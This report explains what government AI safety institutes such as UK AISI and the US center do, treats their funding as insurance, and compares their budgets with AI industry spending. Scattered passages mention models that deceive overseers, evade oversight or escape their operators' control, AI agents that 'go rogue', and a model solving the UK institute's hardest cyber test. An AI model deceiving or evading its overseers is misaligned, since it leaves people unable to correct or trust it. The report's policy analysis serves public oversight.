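# Government AI safety institutes: what they cost and what they are worth as insurance

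## What the institutes are and in what sense they are insurance

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches the risks they pose and advises the government about those risks. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023, and other governments have followed. The institutes deal mostly with frontier models, which are among the most capable at any given time. They rely mainly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The institutes are small for government bodies, and most of them cannot order a company to do anything. The argument for funding them resembles the argument for insurance, in that the government spends a modest sum every year because of a loss that may never happen but could be enormous.

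### Names and history

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, at the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. "UK AISI" is short for both names. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

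The US center has had three names in three years. Joe Biden's administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, where it has remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards American competitiveness and foreign threats (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). In September 2026 Donald Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

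At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes. The countries were the UK, the US, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and Canada. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, which matches the Seoul list if the EU counts as a country. This number probably overstates the network slightly, because signing an agreement is easier than staffing an institute.

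### What an institute does

Testing before release starts when a company gives the institute access to an unreleased model. Staff measure how far the model could help with harmful acts such as a cyber attack, and they look for ways round its safeguards. Late in 2026 UK AISI ran its most advanced cyber test on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff had expected the test to last them for months. The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens, the units in which companies bill for a model's output, according to the Turkish state broadcaster's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* (TRT Haber). The tested version lacked the safeguards against cyber attacks that OpenAI puts into its public models. UK AISI gave the findings to the Prime Minister first and published them on 1 December,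 two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

Testing after release matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and no company can then recall them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have before an attacker can run a model with a given capability on a private machine, without a company monitoring its use.

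The US center also worked with the company Scale AI to write DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 frontier models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale has kept the questions private, because a model trained on them would score well whatever its real ability. Governments that rely on widely published tests soon run into this problem.

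The institutes also do research. The AI Security Institute studies how to make AI systems behave as intended (alignment), how to keep a somewhat misaligned system under control, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and how essential services could withstand AI-related shocks. It also gives grants for outside research on these problems. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it.

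Institutes also advise ministers, sometimes at short notice. On 30 November 2026, at Prime Minister Andy Burnham's request, UK AISI's directors published a briefing they had prepared for him on the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). In the US, the center's head held technical meetings with Anthropic and with officials when the White House was first working out its response to the company's Mythos model. Other bodies do some of the crisis work. The British Budget of autumn 2026 set up a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

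Finally, institutes help write standards, mostly agreed methods of measurement. The US center released a draft guide for public comment in November 2026, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the new federal term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. UK AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

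### What an institute usually lacks

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. It depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and no British law applied. UK AISI regained access after 17 days.

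The US center is in much the same position at home. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 provides for a framework that lets developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly bars using the framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

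An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), contrasts AI safety with car safety. The American road safety regulator crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. An AI safety institute can test models but cannot impose requirements, and it can examine a model before public release only if the developer agrees.

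### Premiums, self-protection and self-insurance

An AI safety institute can only make harmful events rarer or milder. It doesn't compensate anyone for them. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital network, the victims have no claim on UK AISI, and the Treasury receives no payout. Home insurance, by contrast, moves the cost of a fire to the insurer but doesn't make the fire less likely or less damaging.

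Both effects work through the expected loss, *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a harmful event in a given year and *L* is the size of the harm. A house worth £300,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of £300. Insurers charge more than that, and households pay it because they dislike risk. The extra amount they are willing to pay is called the risk premium.

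*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economists terms for two kinds of precaution that are alternatives to an insurance policy. Self-protection is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, *p*, without changing its size, *L*. Replacing old wiring, for example, makes fires less common but no less severe. Self-insurance is spending that lowers *L* without changing *p*. A sprinkler system doesn't prevent fires, but it saves most of the house when one starts.

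The two can be worth the same on average. Suppose new wiring halves the chance of a fire, to one in two thousand, while sprinklers halve the damage, to £150,000. Either one cuts the expected loss from £300 to £150. But if there is a fire, a family with sprinklers loses £150,000 plus the cost of the sprinklers, while a family with new wiring loses the full £300,000 plus the cost of the wiring, which is slightly more than it would have lost by doing nothing.

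In symbols, take a household with wealth *W* that spends *c* on a precaution and gets satisfaction *U* from whatever money it has left. With self-insurance its expected satisfaction is

(1 − *p*) × *U*(*W* − *c*) + *p* × *U*(*W* − *c* − *L*(*c*)),

where the loss *L*(*c*) shrinks as spending rises. With self-protection it is

(1 − *p*(*c*)) × *U*(*W* − *c*) + *p*(*c*) × *U*(*W* − *c* − *L*),

where the probability shrinks and the loss stays put. Someone who dislikes risk has a clear extra reason to buy the sprinklers, because they soften the worst outcome. For the wiring the extra reason may or may not exist, since the spending makes the worst outcome a little worse while making it rarer. It follows that "we are risk-averse, so we should pay more than the expected saving" is a sound argument for some of what an institute does and a doubtful one for the rest.

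The functions divide roughly as follows.

| Function | How it could cut a loss | Kind of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The developer repairs a weakness before an attacker can use it | Self-protection |
| Tests after release | Defenders learn what attackers can now do, and prepare | Some of each |
| Research on alignment and safeguards | Models misbehave less often and are harder to misuse | Self-protection |
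| Research on control and on resilience | A failing model does less damage, and services recover sooner | Mostly self-insurance |
| Advice in a crisis | Ministers contain an incident sooner | Self-insurance |
| Standards | More testers catch dangerous abilities in time | Self-protection |

The labels depend on which event counts as the loss. If the loss is a model escaping its operators' control, research on keeping control of misaligned models makes it less likely and so counts as self-protection. If the loss is the harm that follows once a model has started to misbehave, the same research limits the damage. A single finding can also lead to both kinds of measure. After the GPT-6.2 Astra test, the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations to disconnect any system that did not need the internet, which makes a successful attack less likely,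 and to rehearse their response to an incident, which reduces the harm an attack does.

Compensation also cannot replace everything people lose. Cook and Graham noted in 1977 that governments supply both insurance and protection, and that Ehrlich and Becker's theory suited goods with a proper market price but did not cover unique or irreplaceable things, which have no market substitute. Many of the losses that worry the institutes are of this kind, above all deaths. Insurance can pay a dead person's family but cannot replace the person, so prevention protects against such losses in a way that insurance cannot.

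### Why people who disagree can both want one

Informed people disagree sharply about how hard it will be to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their makers intend (alignment). The insurance comparison appeals to people on both sides because the state pays for the capacity before anyone knows who is right. Homeowners also buy insurance under uncertainty, since someone certain that a house would never burn would not insure it, and no insurer will sell a policy once it is on fire.

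An official who expects alignment to be easy and a colleague who expects it to be very hard both have reason to fund a safety institute, even if they never settle their disagreement. The optimist should still want tests for whether models help with cyber attacks or chemical weapons, because even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous in the hands of a criminal. The pessimist wants people inside government who can recognise a model that is evading oversight, and a government cannot recruit and train them in the week it needs them.

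In a letter quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, UK AISI's directors called themselves "highly uncertain" while warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They added that there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would suffice for much more capable systems.

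Some people would not share this common ground. Someone convinced that present methods cannot work might think an institute worse than useless if a clean test result encourages a release that should not happen. Someone convinced that alignment and misuse are both minor problems would see only the expense. The two officials could also agree on how much to spend on this insurance but disagree about which risks it should cover. Chemistry benchmarks address misuse, such as a poisoner getting help from a chatbot, while work on deception addresses models that mislead their overseers, and neither does much about the other risk.

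### Where the comparison fails

An insurance policy names the event it covers and the sum it pays, and the household can sue if the insurer refuses to pay. An institute's benefit has no such guarantee, because a company has to grant access, the staff have to find the problem, and somebody with authority has to hear about it and act. Even if the money is well spent at every earlier stage, it can achieve nothing if nobody acts.

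This has already been a problem in the US. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Trump administration's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The center seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. The government could block a model, but the people with that power had no duty to listen to the testers. The administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments that June, so outsiders could not act on them either. ABC News reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will mute its findings, while others think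 that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Either could happen, and insurance customers don't normally face that kind of uncertainty.

In Britain the advice spreads more easily, but organisations are still free to ignore it, as they were before the GPT-6.2 Astra test. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the recommendations that followed the test had become more urgent but that none of them was new.

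A law could supply some of the missing terms. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to submit certain models for government review before release. Reviewers would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out their recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. However, MeriTalk explains that the bill would assign the reviews to the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service. The Commerce Department, which houses the US center, would write the regulations. The bill has gone to committee.

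## Counting what an institute costs

If an institute is insurance, its yearly budget is the premium. In 2026, the available figures for the US center's budget were $10 million, $15 million, $20 million, $28 million and $100 million. All five came from the government or members of Congress, but the center could spend only $10 million.

News reports often confuse three stages of American budgeting. In a budget request, the president asks Congress for money. An authorization is a law that permits later spending, usually up to a stated amount, but provides no money. An appropriation is the law that provides the money, and until it passes an agency normally has nothing new to spend. Congress can authorize $20 million for a body and then appropriate half of that, or nothing. British budgeting is simpler. The Treasury agrees spending plans with each department for several years ahead and Parliament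 votes the money annually, so a planned figure is fairly dependable, although the department can still change it.

British and American budget years also differ. The British financial year runs from April to March, so 2026/27 ends in March 2027. The American fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

Each budget below is in the currency the government spends. Comparisons use an approximate rate of £1 to $1.33, at which £60 million is about $80 million. At $1.25 it would be $75 million, and at $1.40, $84 million. That range affects a comparison much less than the choice of budgets does.

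### The British budget year by year

The Foundation Model Taskforce, which grew into UK AISI, began in 2023 with £100 million. Ministers described this as start-up money, not one year's budget. If the money covered the two financial years to March 2025, it averaged £50 million a year. Spending probably started well below that and rose, since the taskforce was still hiring its first researchers in mid-2023.

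Firmer figures are available from 2025/26. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose research and development plans to 2029/30 list £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). Those four years total £240 million, less than half a percent of the £55.4 billion that the department itemised.

In its note, DSIT describes the £60 million as funding "to maintain current operations", although it is 9% less than the £66 million for 2025/26 and the department gave no reason for the drop. The 2025/26 figure may include one-off purchases or grants, in which case regular work could continue unchanged. Even so, if prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT's total research budget, meanwhile, is due to grow in real terms.

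The department also warned that the figures are a guide and may not match the spending it records at the end of each year. It can move money between years and take money from programmes that underspend. The institute competes with AI companies for staff, so if it hires slowly, it could lose part of its £60 million to other uses.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year", although the plan for the year that began in April was £60 million. Articles that quote £66 million for 2026 probably took the figure from the website.

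In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published a few days before the October 2026 Budget, the government promised an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. Neither the Treasury nor the Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, said how many years the money would cover, so any yearly budget figure depends on an assumption about the period.

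| Financial year | Plan of October 2025 | With £120m spread over three years | With £120m spent in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £100m | £120m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £100m | £120m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £100m | £60m |

Three years seems more likely, because it would take the institute to the end of DSIT's published plan, and the same Treasury announcement gave another body, the AI Economics Institute, £23 million "over the next three years". But this is an inference, and if ministers want some of the money spent before April 2027, the average falls to £90 million a year over four years. Either way the increase is large. Over three years, UK AISI would have two thirds more than its plan allowed, and well above the £66 million it had before the dip.

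The institute gets £120 million of the October package, or 29% of the £415 million the Treasury listed. The rest is £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The head of techUK, a trade association, described the wider package as worth more than £600 million, because it also covers chips, adoption and jobs. Using either total as the cost of AI safety testing would overstate it several times over.

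### The American budget

The US center has received far less. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it got $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Congress set the 2026 budget of the center's parent, NIST, at about $1.85 billion.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the statement that lawmakers issued with the 2026 bill. They directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million of it to the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the center less and still comply. In a letter reproduced in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members treat the $10 million as allocated in full.

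The center also borrowed $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund that lends to federal agencies for technology projects. The loan added $5 million a year, bringing the center's funding to about $15 million a year. Including the $10 million both when the center spends it and when a later budget repays it would count the cost to taxpayers twice.

The administration wants a larger center in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by NIST's budget director and policy director, shows a requested increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, puts the new total at $27 million. The two figures probably describe the same request. The committee's staff split the $17.0 million increase for AI at NIST into $16.053 million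 to expand the center and $0.947 million of adjustments to the existing base. Adding only the expansion money to $11.0 million gives about $27 million, and including the adjustments gives $28 million.

The starting point of $11 million is harder to explain, because Congress had allowed up to $10 million. The committee's staff also put 2026 funding for AI at NIST at $56 million, when lawmakers had set a minimum of $55 million. Both figures are $1 million above what Congress had specified, so NIST may have put an extra million into its AI work and counted it towards the center.

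Of the requested increase, about $11 million would pay for more evaluation of American and foreign systems, including the security threats they pose. Another $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models. Funding publication seems to conflict with the administration's decision in June 2026 to stop the center publishing its assessments. The request would also support 34 new posts in NIST's AI work. Dividing $16 million by 34 gives about $470,000 a post, far more than a federal scientist earns, so much of the money must be for other things, such as computing.

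The center would grow while its parent agency, NIST, shrank. The same request would cut NIST's funding from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from removing one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, but the cut is still 28% without them. If the center relies on NIST for laboratories, lawyers and administrators, it might have to spend some of its new money replacing help it used to get free.

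Congress hasn't agreed to the request. The House Appropriations Committee's report on its 2027 spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), includes up to $15 million for the center. The committee tells NIST to use part of that for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify where chips are, but doesn't say how much. If the grants took $5 million, the center would have $10 million left for everything else and would be no better off than in 2026. The committee also gives NIST 180 days to write a voluntary framework covering AI supply chains and model testing, and separate security guidance for open-source models, but specifies no funding for either.

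The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). Senate appropriators followed with a draft in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, more than the administration requested and less than the House committee's $1.3 billion, but gives no separate figure for the center.

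No regular appropriation for fiscal 2027 had become law when the year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that a stopgap law funds military construction largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. If the same rule applies to the center, it has a 72-day share of $10 million, or just under $2 million. Stopgap laws usually bar agencies from starting new activities, so the center can't begin the requested expansion by spending money it expects from a later bill. In mid-November the Senate committee's chair had not said when, or whether, it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the White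 House was already listing the exceptions it wanted in the next stopgap.

### Bills that would permit more

Apart from the request, the two largest sums come from proposals to authorize money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would permit $120 million of spending over six years but provide no money until appropriators acted. Its practical value is that the next administration would find it harder to close a center established by law.

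Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it because, FedScoop reported, he said nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. At a hearing in July he repeated that the need would be "closer to $100 million a year". The same figure appears in a discussion draft of June 2026, a possible bill that lawmakers circulated for comment. There are also detailed costings of a larger center, but neither they nor the draft provides any funding.

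| Sum for the US center | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10m a year, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Congressional appropriations | Provided |
| $10m over two years | Technology Modernization Fund | Provided, as a loan |
| $28m (or $27m), fiscal 2027 | The administration's request | Proposal |
| Up to $15m, fiscal 2027 | House Appropriations Committee | Approved in committee, not law |
| $20m a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | H.R. 9363 | Authorization, approved in committee |
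| $100m | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Draft authorization |

### What the headline figure omits

Even a correct budget figure misses resources that an institute uses without paying for them, such as staff or computers that a company provides for free. A finance minister who wants to know what the institute costs the Treasury can ignore these gifts. But anyone comparing the resources the institute uses with the harm it avoids has to count them, because those people and machines could have been doing something else.

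Computing is probably the largest cost missing from UK AISI's budget. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, through the national AI Research Resource and a programme to build an exascale machine, in the fastest class of supercomputers. Other researchers use the same machines, so only the institute's share should count towards its cost. If the machines last five years, they cost £300 million a year before electricity, and each 1% of capacity is worth £3 million a year. At 5%, the institute would be using £15 million of computing a year, a quarter of its planned budget. The figure is lower until all the machines are finished.

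Priority access to shared computing has value beyond the hours used. It saves some waiting in a quiet month, but much of the reason to pay for it is that the institute could test a dangerous model at once in a crisis, while other users queue.

The October announcement also included up to £200 million of AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, but these support the new AI Biosecurity Lab, not UK AISI. The credits are hard to value because the lab may not use them all, and a credit with a list price of £1 presumably costs the company less than £1 to provide. A cautious accountant would record only the credits the lab used, at a discount, and keep them separate from cash.

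The important gift to UK AISI is early access to models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardest cyber test for $50 in tokens, so a thousand such runs would cost $50,000, less than 0.1% of the planned budget. But nobody sells access to unreleased models. When UK AISI lost that access for 17 days in September 2026, its budget did not change, and more money could not have replaced the access. Free access therefore adds almost nothing to the institute's measured cost, even though the benefits depend on it. The gift is also awkward because it comes from the companies whose products the institute tests.

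When another department or a university lends an expert to an institute and keeps paying the salary, the institute's accounts leave out that cost. An estimate of what the institute costs should include the full cost of employing that person for the time on loan. For example, ten people at £150,000 each would add £1.5 million.

Staff who accept less than the market rate also subsidize an institute, though less visibly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the government struggles to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more at companies, and that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". If 20 people each gave up $300,000 a year to do that, they would forgo $6 million a year in total, more than half of the center's appropriation. Economists would count that money as a cost if the higher salaries reflect what these people would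 have produced elsewhere, but they would disagree about whether they do.

Joint grants raise the opposite danger, of counting money twice. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside research on alignment, with contributions from other funders. UK AISI's own contribution is presumably already in its £60 million, so only the partners' share is extra. Without a split, the project could add at most the whole £27 million, or £9 million a year over three years, and the true addition must be smaller. If a partner is another public body, its contribution also comes out of that body's budget, so adding it again to a total for all British public spending on AI safety would count it twice.

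Together, these give a rough account for Britain in 2026/27. Only the first line is a published figure, and the others depend on the assumptions above.

| Item | Yearly sum | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned budget | £60m | DSIT |
| Supercomputer time, at 5% of capacity | £15m | Other public budgets |
| Partners' share of the Alignment Project, at most | £9m | Other funders |
| Ten staff on loan | £1.5m | Their usual employers |
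| Total | £85.5m | |

The total of £85.5 million is about 40% above the headline figure. Supercomputer time is the least certain item, and if the institute used 1% of capacity, the total would be £73.5 million. Adding £40 million a year from the Budget would raise the £85.5 million to £125.5 million if the institute's use of free resources did not grow along with its staff, though it probably would.

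The same calculation for the US center would start from $10 million and add whatever NIST supplies without charge, plus contributions such as the work Scale AI's staff put into the DualChem chemistry test. Help worth $5 million a year would raise the American total by 50%, compared with about 4% for the British one.

UK AISI's budget should not include Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which acts on the institute's findings, or the new National Agentic Security Unit, which will handle incidents. But if the institute is given credit for an attack that those bodies stopped after reading its test results, part of their cost must also be counted.

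### Why comparisons of Britain and America disagree

Because each country has several budget figures, two careful writers can publish different ratios of British to US funding. One compares Britain's £60 million ($80 million) with the $10 million that Congress appropriated, a ratio of eight to one. The other compares the £66 million on UK AISI's website ($88 million) with $15 million for the US center, a ratio of about six to one. The $15 million could be either the House committee's proposal for 2027 or the center's old appropriation plus half of the Technology Modernization Fund loan.

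If the $15 million is the House figure, the second ratio is flawed because it compares a British year that ended in March 2026 with an American year that began that October, for which the money was only proposed. If it is the loan, the comparison at least uses money that the center received. Eight to one better describes 2026 because it compares the British plan for 2026/27 with the last American appropriation to become law, and the stopgap has kept American funding at roughly that rate.

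The full range is wide:

| British figure | Against $10m (appropriated) | Against $15m (House committee) | Against $28m (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60m, plan for 2026/27 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| £66m, 2025/26 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| £100m, with the Budget money over three years | 13.3 | 8.9 | 4.8 |

The bottom row covers 2027/28. If Congress keeps renewing the 2026 level, Britain will spend about 13 times as much on its institute that year as the United States does on its own, or closer to five times as much if Congress grants the whole request.

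NIST's AI work outside the center received at least $45 million in 2026, and some of it concerns the measurement of AI systems. Counting all $55 million of NIST's AI funding as the American institute's budget reduces the British lead to about 1.5 to one. This understates the lead because it includes a good deal of general AI research and leaves out comparable British work, such as projects funded by UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, from its £9.2 billion annual budget. Still, a national government's effort extends beyond its institute's budget.

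### Budgets in other countries

Outside Britain and America, the figures differ even more in what they cover. Canada's is the closest to a simple budget. Its government announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024, an average of C$10 million a year, which is somewhat less than the American appropriation. Singapore named an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on technologies that make digital systems trustworthy. That sum predates the institute and also covers privacy tools and other work outside AI safety, so it overstates what Singapore set aside for testing advanced models. Both countries' figures are founding commitments, not current spending.

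The EU's AI Office is more like an institute and a regulator combined. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, so its costs include lawyers and enforcement staff whom UK AISI doesn't need. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside larger public bodies, Japan's in the Information-technology Promotion Agency and South Korea's in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Like NIST, these hosts can supply offices, administrators and researchers, so a budget that lists only the institute's own programme money would understate its cost.

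## Comparing the budgets with AI developers' and philanthropists' spending

Every institute's budget is tiny compared with the AI industry's capital spending. In spring 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were on course to spend $725 billion that year on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). UK AISI's planned £60 million, or $80 million, is about one nine-thousandth of that. The same budget looks generous when compared with other industry figures.

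Such comparisons use three different costs. A final training run is the computing that produces the released version of a model. Research computing adds the experiments, trial versions and abandoned models that come before the final run. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years and also serve customers who have nothing to do with frontier models.

### Training one model

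Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of final training runs back to 2016 in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Several of them worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's costs. They counted only the value the hardware lost during each run, plus electricity, because chips outlast any single run. If a company buys $1 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over four years, a three-month run uses up one sixteenth of that value, so its hardware cost is $62.5 million.

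Epoch AI also priced runs at cloud rental rates. For a few important models it added staff pay, and estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. The cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

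Growth since then looks somewhat slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, by which time the most expensive known training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Over the forty months after GPT-4's release, that is close to a doubling every year, the bottom of the 2024 range. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have multiplied the cost by about 18. Poleg cautions that the estimates are very uncertain, and the chart may miss runs whose details companies have kept secret.

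When a company doesn't disclose its hardware, estimators can start from the number of arithmetic operations the training took. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did this for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose models of the period came out mostly in 2025. Their formula is

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

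where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Take a model that needed 10²⁵ operations, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ a second that manage a quarter of that in practice. It needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu allowed for chips reaching anything from 15% to 35% of their peak in the main phase of training, and for prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Those ranges put the same model anywhere between $12 million and $56 million.

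### Research computing and capital spending

Final training runs account for a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. Z.ai spent $27 million of its $216 million on final runs (12.3%), and MiniMax spent $32 million of its $141 million (22.6%). The two Chinese companies disclosed their totals, each covering a year of spending, when they went public.

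The available totals for 2026 combine spending on research with the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than these costs, and its share prospectus shows that computing fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55%, or $8.95 billion, in the first half of 2026, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

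Capital spending is even larger, but less closely tied to frontier models. After the third-quarter results, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the four companies' plans for the year at $720–740 billion. Some of that money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026), and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

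The table divides the two main institute budgets by each industry figure. For example, $80 million is 16% of the $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024.

| Industry figure | Amount | UK AISI ($80m) as a share | US center ($10m) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's final runs, one year to mid-2025 | $27m | about 300% | 38% |
| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | $500m | 16% | 2% |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5bn | 1.6% | 0.2% |
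| Anthropic's computing, third quarter of 2026 at a yearly rate | $40bn | 0.2% | 0.025% |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | $50bn | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $730bn | 0.011% | 0.0014% |

The first three rows compare a 2026 budget with older costs, which makes the institutes' budgets look relatively larger. Even so, the comparison depends far more on the choice of row than on the choice of year. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), the four companies and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in the latest quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of UK AISI's yearly budget in 46 minutes.

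### Whether a small ratio means underfunding

It is tempting to conclude from 46 minutes that the institute needs more money. The trouble is that training cost measures neither how dangerous a model is nor how much work it takes to test. Z.ai spends very little by the standards of the frontier, so a rule that tied testing to training cost would give its models almost no attention. Yet its open-weight GLM-5.2 was only months behind closed models on UK AISI's cyber tests. (Z.ai's spending figures predate GLM-5.2, which probably cost more, though the point would survive a tenfold increase.)

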